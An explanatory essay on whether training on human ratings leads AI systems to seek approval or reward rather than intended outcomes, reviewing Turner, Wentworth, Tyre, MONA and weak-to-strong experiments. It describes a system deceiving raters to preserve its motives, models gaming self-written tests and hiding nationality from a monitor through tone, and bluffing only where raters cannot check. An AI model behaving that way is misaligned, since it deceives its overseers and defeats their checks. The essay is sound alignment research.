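Critics reply that training selects for high reward, whatever the robot was thinking about. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. This answer works only while the three coincide. Wentworth's argument concerns cases where raters make mistakes and approval differs from what they wanted,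 so training no longer favours seeking approval and seeking what they wanted equally.

For those cases, Turner makes the different point that training can only reinforce what a system does. Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to reach the best possible policy, but the proofs assume very thorough exploration, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner compares a system that never tries a highly rewarded action to a person who could get an enormous reward from cocaine on the other side of the world but never travels there.

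### Tyre's dilemma

Tyre has a similar doubt, based on the order in which a system learns. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, he argues that by the time a system can model its raters, training has already given it simple motives, and that some of these may survive until release. "Don't hurt the humans" seems to him much easier to arrive at than "do whatever these raters would score highly", though he wonders if he is being anthropocentric.

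His hope depends on the system generalising from its lessons, but not all the way to the process that produced them. If it generalises too little, it avoids the acts that developers penalised but takes the highest-rated harmful option that nobody listed. Tyre calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If it generalises too far, it becomes averse only to stabbings that raters would mark down, so its aversion would not stop it from stabbing someone when the raters would never find out.

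Tyre suspects that his intuition may fail in the limit, because every rating fits "satisfy the rating process" at least as well as it fits the plain lesson, such as "don't hurt people". Suppose an ideal reasoner starts out 1,000 times more confident in the plain lesson. Most ratings fit both ideas equally and change nothing, but suppose each rating error is ten times more likely under "satisfy the rating process". After three errors the reasoner considers the two ideas equally likely, and after six it favors "satisfy the rating process" by 1,000 to one, so the head start only delays the result. Early motives can last only if training differs from ideal reasoning in a way that makes the order of lessons matter.

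People and AI systems might differ in how much effort thinking takes. Tyre observes that people could work out their personal advantage in every dealing with a friend, but the calculation takes effort and the friend may notice, so simply caring about friends works about as well. He expects this to protect simple motives less in AI systems, which can have far more computing capacity than a brain.

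### An intermediate node that is good enough

Thane Ruthenis suggested another reason why order might matter in a reply to Turner's webcam case, and developed it in *Convergence Towards World-Models* (2022). He represents the environment as a causal graph, in which each node is a quantity and each arrow a causal influence. A simplified version is

a → m → r ← e

The system controls its action a, and the node r determines its reward. The node m lies between a and r, and e stands for everything else that affects r. The system starts with no model of this structure. It builds its model of the world outwards from what it can observe and do, so it represents m before r.

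However, the system earns reward from the start, so it develops *heuristics*, or rules for acting, with whatever model it has. Once it can represent m, it may learn that high m has gone with high reward, and adopt a heuristic that keeps m high. If e matters little, controlling m might earn 95 of 100 possible points. Once the system can also represent r, a new heuristic aimed at r can add at most five more. In the webcam case, m might be a person's amusement, which comes before the smile and the button press.

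Ruthenis then adds what he calls friction. Heuristics gain weight as they succeed, and when two conflict, the one with more weight usually wins. A new heuristic can displace an old one if it earns ten times as much, but not if it earns only 1.1 times as much, so the system keeps controlling m after it understands r.

The strength of this friction depends on the learning rule. Suppose the system picks each heuristic with a probability proportional to the total reward it has earned so far, and the old heuristic starts with 100 times the total of a new one. If the new heuristic earns ten times as much per use, on average it catches up by the time the old one's total has grown by about two thirds. If it earns 1.1 times as much, it catches up only after the old one's total has grown by a factor of 10²⁰, which no training run would reach.

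Policy-gradient training has much less friction. If a network simply chooses between two heuristics, with one adjustable score for each, its average rate of change is

d/dt log(p_new / p_old) = 2α · p_new · p_old · (R_new − R_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities of choosing each heuristic, and R_new and R_old are the rewards they earn. The time the new heuristic needs to catch up is inversely proportional to its advantage in reward. If the old heuristic earns 1, a new one that earns 1.1 takes 90 times as long to catch up as one that earns 10. An advantage of 1 per cent, which ten misjudged cases in a thousand would give, takes ten times as long as an advantage of 10 per cent. When the new heuristic starts out rare, halving its initial probability roughly doubles the wait. A real network is far more complicated, but the calculation shows that a small advantage may be enough if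 training lasts long enough and the system sometimes tries the new heuristic.

Ruthenis expects a system without friction to end up optimising the reward function, or more probably to seize the mechanism that delivers the reward. Wentworth's prediction therefore resembles Ruthenis's frictionless case. Ruthenis also limits his claim mainly to systems that don't yet plan strategically, since a strategic planner that wanted reward could judge a new heuristic on its merits without waiting for it to build a track record.

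Even with plenty of friction, the surviving motive might not be a kind one. In the webcam case, the smile comes one step before the button press, so Ruthenis thinks a robot is about as unlikely to come to value the smile as the button press. He expects it to value something earlier in the chain, which could be very strange. Tyre gives a more hopeful example from evolution. People did not come to care much about genetic fitness, but they did come to care about status, which still motivates them in careers that no distant ancestor could have imagined. This shows that a proxy can keep motivating people in new circumstances, although those who seek status may judge it differently from those who have to live with the results.

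### One planner or many habits?

Wentworth replied to Turner that training also favours compact solutions. If a behaviour depends on fewer parameters, the rest can take any value, so more of the possible networks will show that behaviour. If each parameter that matters must fall within a particular tenth of its range, a solution that needs ten more such parameters occupies only a ten-billionth as much of the parameter space. Wentworth argued that a general planner with a simple goal is much more compact than a large set of habits for particular situations, and that Turner's collection of triggered responses could probably be ruled out.

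In his argument, the planner's goal could be smiles, button presses, or any other compact goal that correlated almost perfectly with reward in training. The argument therefore counts against a system made of many separate habits, but less against Tyre's idea that a motive learned early could become the goal of a general planner.

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes this argument. He points out that a short program can be extremely slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts a computation of fixed size. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If it uses this capacity to compare possible actions, it has less left for computing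 a good action directly. He allows that search might still work better in tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomised mazes.

Wentworth answered that he used "search" to mean any general procedure that takes a goal and returns a plan, not specifically trying one candidate after another. Such a procedure could include analogies, stored solutions and rules of thumb. Turner then asked whether they still disagreed, since the collection of computations he expected would include stored solutions and rules of thumb. Another participant suggested that a compact network might have different goals in different situations, because it could compress its goals as well as its plans by learning a short rule that generates a goal to suit each one.

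Vendrov's budget also describes a single pass through a network. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them far more sequential steps and makes explicit planning more feasible. This written reasoning also gives researchers more insight, though still imperfect, into how models reason. For that reason, the forum question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* calls for a fresh look at shard theory, the wider theory behind Turner's view. Shard theory holds that reinforcement builds many motives, called shards, that become active in different situations, and that the order of training strongly affects which ones form.

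Even if training favours simplicity, the preference may be too weak to determine whether a model's goal becomes "high ratings" or "happy people". In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith estimated how many parameters a simpler goal might save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

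The real saving would be even smaller, because a model that understands its training needs those concepts whatever its goal. The goal adds only the parameters that connect a concept to the part of the model that plans. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, so at one parameter per bit the connection takes about 50 parameters out of a trillion. He treats this as a rough guide to intuition, since nobody knows how a network turns a concept into a goal. If he is even roughly right, the rewards a system receives should matter much more than the simplicity of its goal.

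### Motives that protect themselves

An early motive might also survive because the system defends it. Tyre appeals to a folk theorem about Gandhi, who does not want people killed and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them. Similarly, a system that understood its training would have a reason to keep its aims from changing. Turner used similar reasoning to argue that the cleaning robot would leave its button alone.

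A system in training may protect a motive by earning high ratings. Tyre describes a scenario he calls a "reverse treacherous turn", in which the system predicts its raters' errors and goes along with them so that training doesn't change its motives. After release, it acts on those motives, which would be some mixture of exploiting the ratings and not hurting people. Tyre admits that he has talked himself into a bizarre scenario.

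This defence of his view also has a serious drawback. The kind motive survives only because the system deceives its developers, and a harmful motive could survive the same way. Developers could not tell from good ratings which motive the system had. Much depends on timing, because training may keep moving a system's motives towards approval until the system understands enough to stop the process. A system that gains this understanding early might preserve an aversion to hurting people, but one that gains it late may have little left to preserve except a wish to please raters.

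Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the competing arguments into one causal graph in December 2025. In its *behavioral selection model*, a motive tends to last if it causes behaviour that gets the motive selected. An aversion to harm could therefore last because it leads directly to well-rated behaviour, or because it leads the system to seek high ratings in order to protect the aversion. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) warns that systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes after release, depending on their motives. It also acknowledges that the model omits an important possibility, that a system might change its own motives by reflecting on them. Such reflection could undo an early motive that training had left in place.

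### How the view has changed since 2022

In September 2023, Turner narrowed the claim of *Reward is not the optimization target* by adding a note that limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its results and do not plan with a separate model of the world. REINFORCE is one such method, and proximal policy optimisation, which developers commonly use in RLHF, is another. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and the exchange prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Some designs do aim at reward explicitly. Turner gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions by calculating which will bring the most reward.

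By 2025 Turner had also withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he had argued that a system early in training had no more reason to think "this will bring reward" than a robot tidying a blue room had to think "this will make the wall blue". A language model, however, is trained on text about reward before its first round of reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. That text may also include claims that clever AI systems always pursue reward, and the model may come to behave that way as a result. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022.

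Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that seeks reward itself. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal. Finding an unintended way to complete a task would not count. A model that adopts the confident tone its raters overrate might not meet this test either, so Turner's prediction could hold even if training on approval led systems away from the intended outcome.

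The same correction weakens Tyre's account of early training, in which a system learns simple lessons before it has learned anything about raters. A pretrained language model may have learned a good deal about raters before anyone rates it. But it may also have the beginnings of better motives than a few penalties could teach. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, an aversion to hurting people could come from human writing and be present before the first rating. Tyre's early motives would then have a richer source, but it is unclear whether long training on flawed ratings would refine the Assistant or gradually turn it into a character that mainly seeks approval.

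### Halfway through training

The two views disagree most clearly about a model that can predict its raters' mistakes but still has habits it formed before it could. Suppose raters marked down its clumsy bluffs early in training, and it learned to admit doubt. It now writes well enough that raters slightly prefer its confident errors to admissions of doubt on questions they cannot check. When asked which answer would score higher, it correctly picks the bluff.

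If Wentworth is right, the model should begin to bluff on those questions as training continues, even though the advantage is small. It should keep admitting doubt where raters can catch a bluff. If developers tell it that an expert will now check every answer, and it believes them, it should stop bluffing at once.

If early motives persist, the model should keep admitting doubt even though it knows that bluffing scores higher, and new information about the grader should make little difference. It should start bluffing mainly where bluffing scores much higher. The order of training should also matter. A second copy trained first on questions that raters can't check should learn to bluff, and should keep bluffing after training on questions they can check, at least where the penalty is mild. Wentworth's view gives more reason to expect the two copies to become alike once both understand their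 raters.

Researchers can look for these patterns by testing copies of a model saved at different points in training. A single copy would not be enough, because a model that still admits doubt halfway through might have a lasting motive or one that training is slowly replacing. Only further training on the same ratings could show whether the habit keeps weakening.

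## The view that rating errors can be measured and corrected

Wentworth, Turner and Tyre mostly ask what a system will learn from a given set of ratings. Developers can also change the ratings and the training. They can have people judge new outputs from a partly trained policy, give those people better tools, and adjust the time horizon used in training. Practitioners argue that such measures can keep approval close enough to the intended outcome, as the white lines did for the robot hand.

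In Wentworth's calculation, the loss had a limit only if ratings were accurate for every output the system might search through. Here, ratings need to be accurate only for the outputs the policy gives now and those it could start giving before the next check, because one round of training changes a policy only a limited amount, particularly with a penalty on KL distance.

### New ratings for new behaviour

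Developers can collect ratings repeatedly, in a loop. The policy answers a batch of prompts and raters compare the answers. Developers add these comparisons to the old ones, refit the reward model and train the policy against it for a while. Then they repeat the process with a new batch of answers from the changed policy. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that data collection often involves active learning, which means asking for the comparisons that would improve the reward model most. When Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent without collecting new ratings during training, it played endless volleys.

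The loop is good at finding errors in the reward model because training makes them more visible. Suppose the reward model scores an odd kind of answer far too highly, and the policy gives that kind of answer once in 10,000 times. A batch of 1,000 answers has about a one in ten chance of containing one, so developers will probably miss the error. Training then makes such answers more common. Once they are 1 per cent of the total, a batch of 1,000 will contain about ten, and raters can reject them.

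This view assumes that a few bad outputs do little harm before anyone catches them, which is true of a garbled summary but not of a system that takes control of its raters. It also assumes that raters recognise a fault when they see it. If they don't, new ratings will reinforce the fault.

Developers can find the raters' own mistakes by giving a random sample of past comparisons to experts who have more time, or who can run the code and look up the citations. If the experts overturn 40 of 400 verdicts, the raters' error rate is about 10 per cent, give or take three points. If they overturn 25 per cent of the verdicts that favoured a confident answer and 5 per cent of the rest, the raters are overvaluing confidence. Developers can then change the instructions to raters or train a reward model that discounts confidence.

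Adding more raters is no substitute for a better judge. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a simple proof. Let f be the truth and let supervisor j report

g_j = f + e_j

where e_j is that supervisor's error. Now add any quantity h to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error. All the reports stay the same, so no amount of comparison between supervisors can reveal an error they share. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which two supervisors report exactly the same things. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor does worse than that supervisor, and in the other it does better. Whatever method someone uses to tell which, without true labels it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

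A modest number of trustworthy labels can close the gap. For linear learners, the number needed to choose among m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unresolved directions, however large the student's internal representation is. The proofs cover only these learners, though the point about shared errors applies to any learner. The result is somewhat reassuring for practitioners when good labels are expensive but obtainable. Nobody can supply such labels for advice whose harm appears after twenty years, or for a false belief that experts also hold.

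### Help for raters

Model-written critiques assist the rater instead of replacing them. After the policy gives an answer, a second model, or another copy of the same one, lists specific faults in it. The rater checks those faults and then scores the answer. This is useful when confirming a fault is easier than finding it.

Suppose raters working alone notice the fault in 30 of 100 bad answers. A critic then points out a real fault in 80 of the 100, and raters confirm nine in ten of those. If the critic is as likely to succeed on faults raters would have missed as on faults they would have noticed, raters now catch about 80 of the bad answers. But the critic may also object to 20 of 100 good answers and convince raters half the time, so that they wrongly mark down ten. If developers reward the critic whenever raters accept its objections, it gets the same reward for a convincing false objection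 as for a true one. Developers can partly avoid this by planting known errors in answers and rewarding the critic for finding them, but the critic then learns most about the kinds of error that people thought to plant.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, a rater reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Suppose a forty-page proof of a false theorem has one bad line. A rater who would never have found that line can check it once the opponent points to it. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If a plausible falsehood takes one sentence to state and ten pages to refute, the winner may simply be the more persuasive debater, and training will reinforce whatever won. Debate also doesn't help with a fault that neither model can explain to the rater.

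### Shorter horizons for training

Some exploits take several steps, and a rater who looks at each step may see nothing wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop training from rewarding such plans, even when nobody can detect them. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the policy to choose each action a_i in situation s_i so as to maximise

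r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ]

where r is the reward for a single step and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The sum gives the policy a reason to set up rewards for later. MONA removes it and maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what actually follows. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer at the time.

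One of the team's three test environments resembles the robot hand case. An agent on a grid earns a point for each block it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent that optimised over many steps learned to push one block in front of the camera and then score with both. The MONA agent scored once, as intended.

In the second environment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for correct tests, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but did better on those tests. Both models tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The setting is somewhat artificial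 because the researchers prompted the model to begin as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

In the third, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It presented a Welsh teacher's thin finances as a point in her favour, but presented the same finances as a worry when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

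In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably because the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, which shaped what it tried. The result fits Turner's point that training can only reinforce what a system does.

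MONA depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model went on to decide, the policy learned to signal nationality to the copy through tone, and the exploit returned. This rules out some otherwise attractive help for raters. For example, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to show raters the simulated results of an answer in order to reduce *sycophancy*, which is telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Farquhar and colleagues think it will be safer for future systems to rely on raters' foresight and use other methods to deal with sycophancy.

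MONA alone does not address sycophancy, because a flattering answer takes only one step. The policy also still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of each action. And since it learns only plans that make sense to people, it would be unlikely to discover anything like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before they saw that it was brilliant. The researchers propose MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for current ones. Even for those future systems, it replaces a harder problem with an easier one that still has to be solved.

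### Concepts that ratings only need to pick out

The agent controlling the robot hand learned about grasping only from ratings, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about honesty, kindness and good workmanship before anyone rates it. On this argument, the model already has a concept of a truthful answer, so ratings only have to indicate which of its existing concepts should guide its behaviour.

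On Carlsmith's figures, 50 reliable yes-or-no labels could in principle be enough to identify the intended concept, if each one ruled out half of the remaining concepts. A few wrong labels among thousands might not matter if no simple concept fits the mistakes.

Wentworth's objection applies here too, because the model also learns from the same text what raters approve, and that concept fits both the correct and the incorrect labels. The argument from pretrained concepts therefore depends on whether a capable model trained on flawed labels learns what the labeller meant or what the labeller would say, which is a question for experiments.

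### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the first direct test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They could not yet test people supervising a superhuman model, so they had small language models supervise large ones.

They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, making its usual mistakes. They then trained a large pretrained model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their measure was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

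PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a score measured against correct labels, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 0.5. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks, including ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40 per cent when supervisor and student were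 close in size. On these puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap with a given supervisor.

The method did worst on the third task, reward modeling on comparisons of ChatGPT answers, which was the task closest to RLHF. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20.

The students did copy mistakes, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 85 per cent of the time, the student must repeat at least half of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the labels should learn to imitate its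 supervisor perfectly.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. A modified training objective rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80, although it slightly hurt smaller students. Passing labels up through a chain of intermediate models improved results on chess but not on preferences. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 points on preferences.

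Another result supports the argument from pretrained concepts. The researchers used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the large model's internal activations, and it averaged 72 per cent accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels, a classifier trained the same way reached 78 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for full training on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels made the intended concept easier to extract from the model's activations, even though its answers repeated some of the labels' errors.

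Most of this does not refute Wentworth's argument. Burns and colleagues themselves note that their large models had not learned from text written by small models, so the small models' mistakes may have been unusually hard to imitate. Future systems will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and may imitate human mistakes easily. The team also did not train a policy against the reward model, so the experiment could not show whether a policy would have exploited the remaining errors.

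### Replications and failures since 2023

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, replicated the basic effect using supervisors with half a billion parameters and students with eight billion. The students consistently beat their supervisors on 21 language datasets. Most attempts to improve on plain training failed, and only a version of the confidence objective showed possible signs of helping consistently.

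Theorists have tried to explain why a student model doesn't simply copy its weaker teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual assumptions: the student has greater capacity than its teacher, its training favours simple solutions more strongly, or training stops before it has absorbed all the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, and attributes much of the limit on its performance to the weak model's quality. In the main case Li and Cai analyse, the student filters out errors it cannot represent and fully inherits the rest. If something similar holds for language models, they should filter out raters' random mistakes but inherit systematic human prejudices, which they have learned to represent from their training text.

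Spurious features can also remove the student's advantage over its teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In their linear model, a student with enough labels always beats its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' data. If the proportions differ, the advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about recovered some of the loss across ten pairs of models. A policy in training keeps changing the mix of outputs that raters see, so a similar mismatch seems likely in RLHF unless the ratings are updated as the policy changes.

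In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a recent project published by Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences. The best method recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels (a PGR of 0.23). One of the four methods trained the strong model to write critiques for its weak supervisor, and it too closed less than a quarter of the gap. However, the supervisor was a very small language model, and a person might make better use of a critique.

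The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Within five days, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. One of their methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, is almost a literal case of measuring and correcting rating errors. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better is still about 73 per cent, but if the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, it falls to about 31 per cent.

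The method estimates reliability without correct labels, so a mistake that both models make goes uncorrected. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against the correct labels. Nobody would have such a program for a task beyond human judgement. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences badly and do not regard the failure as fundamental.

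### Four disputed questions

The practitioners' case is therefore much stronger for errors that somebody can check than for errors that everyone shares. How far that limits it depends on how systems behave in training, and the three views disagree about this on four questions:

1. Do systems latch on to surface features first? Practitioners hope that pretraining makes the intended concept easier to learn than a surface feature, and that new ratings will remove the features that slip through. If Turner and Tyre are right that early motives last, whatever a system learns first will matter long afterwards.
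2. How do optimisation pressure and capability change the gap between ratings and the intended outcome? Wentworth expects it to widen as systems search harder and further from familiar cases. Practitioners expect better reward models and fresh ratings to keep it small.
3. Do systems learn to exploit human judgement? Wentworth expects training to favour this wherever raters make predictable mistakes. Practitioners need help for raters to improve faster than the policy's ability to mislead them.
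4. Do systems model their graders and act on that model? Wentworth predicts that a system will change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change, while a system with lasting early motives should change little. Practitioners have a stake in the answer too, because an audit reveals little about a system that behaves well only when it expects one.

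## Do systems latch on to surface features first?

According to the three-stage hypothesis, training on approval strengthens surface features that correlate with high ratings before the system has a good grasp of what raters wanted or how they judge. Researchers have repeatedly shown that reward models pick up such features, but have done much less to find out whether the features come first.

### How length comes to earn reward

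Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, and the longer answer wins 70 per cent of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model then gives the longer answer an advantage w for which

σ(w) = 0.7, so w = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

A policy can gain this 0.85 without improving its answers. If the reference policy gives the long version of an answer half the time, the optimal policy gives it 70 per cent of the time with τ = 1, 84 per cent with τ = 0.5 and more than 99.9 per cent with τ = 0.1. A moderate preference among raters can therefore lead the policy to give the long version almost every time.

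The reward model may also extrapolate. If the longer answers had 100 extra words on average, the model may learn to add 0.85 points for every 100 extra words. An answer with 300 extra words would then gain about 2.5 points, as much as a real improvement that would win 93 per cent of comparisons.

Length can gain weight even if raters pay no attention to it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They divide an answer's features into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones. With one feature of each kind, scaled so that the squared difference between two answers averages 1, their result reduces to

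θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

Here θ_s is the weight that training gives to length. The averages μ_c and μ_s are how much the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one in quality and length, respectively. The correlation between these two differences is ρ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The formula holds while differences in score stay small.

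The product ρμ_c is the extra length that quality alone would explain. If raters judge only quality and the model measures quality perfectly, chosen answers are longer by exactly this amount and length gets no weight. Moya and colleagues prove that this exact match is the exception. Length gains weight if raters like length for its own sake, or if the model measures quality poorly, because length is then a useful second clue. Collecting more comparisons from the same source does not remove this weight, since the averages stay the same.

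### Robots that failed with perfect raters

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* how badly this can go even without rating errors. *Causal confusion* means mistaking something that accompanied success in the data for its cause. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used a formula for the true reward to label about 52,000 comparisons per task and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

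| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of a short distance between them. A spoon behind the person's head therefore scored better than one at the mouth. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave the spinning version a high score.

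The reaching robot's joint angles and speeds did not affect the true reward. When the researchers removed these irrelevant inputs from the reward model, the policy did much better, and its performance fell almost in proportion to the number they left in. Accuracy on new comparisons did not reliably reveal the problem, since some reward models that were more than 99 per cent accurate still produced bad policies.

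These failures came from the reward model, because the labels it learned from were correct. A person who saw the spinning robot could have given it a low rating, so the results support the practitioners' case for collecting new ratings as the policy changes. They also show that a developer who checks only accuracy on old data may see no reason to collect new ratings.

### Longer answers in early chat models

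In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the apparent gain from RLHF was just longer output. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with artificially generated preferences (RLCD). On WebGPT, average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

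To separate length from other changes, the team sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much training raised the reward within each band. Improvement at a given length accounted for 2 per cent of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is rough because outputs from before and after training rarely fell in the same band. The figure was 15 per cent with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together.

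The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for being close to a target length. Language models compared the trained policy's outputs with the starting model's. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. It won 64 per cent on RLCD and 59 per cent on Stack, where ordinary RLHF won 63 and 58 per cent.

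A preference for length among these artificial raters may explain part of the result, but not all of it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight outputs from the starting model won only 48 per cent of comparisons, although these outputs were longer on average than those of the policy trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, training on length, a crude proxy, led to some real improvement, and the learned reward models added little to it.

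### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Newer work isolates one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models with two to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. It also tested three chat models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For example, the jargon version of an answer about why exercise is healthy included the phrase "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote the result without the feature, so that both versions carried the marks of machine rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the models' choices.

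Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The reward models disagreed on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, which is worse than chance, but on only about 15 per cent of the formatting pairs. Models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, so if heavy formatting is a fault, it lies with the raters as well as the reward model.

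Some of these preferences may come from the training data. When only one of two answers had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent, which by the Bradley–Terry formula would justify a score advantage of only about 0.18. The reward models therefore seem to have amplified a slight tendency in the data into a strong preference for jargon. Extrapolation may explain part of this, since the rewritten answers were probably much denser with jargon than ordinary ones.

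The chat models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they still disagreed with the majority on 40.6 per cent of the individual pairs. A grader can therefore choose flattery about as often as people do overall and still choose it in the wrong pairs.

Some of the disagreement must be noise, because when people are evenly split, the majority view of three people is close to random. The test also covered only single questions in English, and flattery may matter more over a long conversation.

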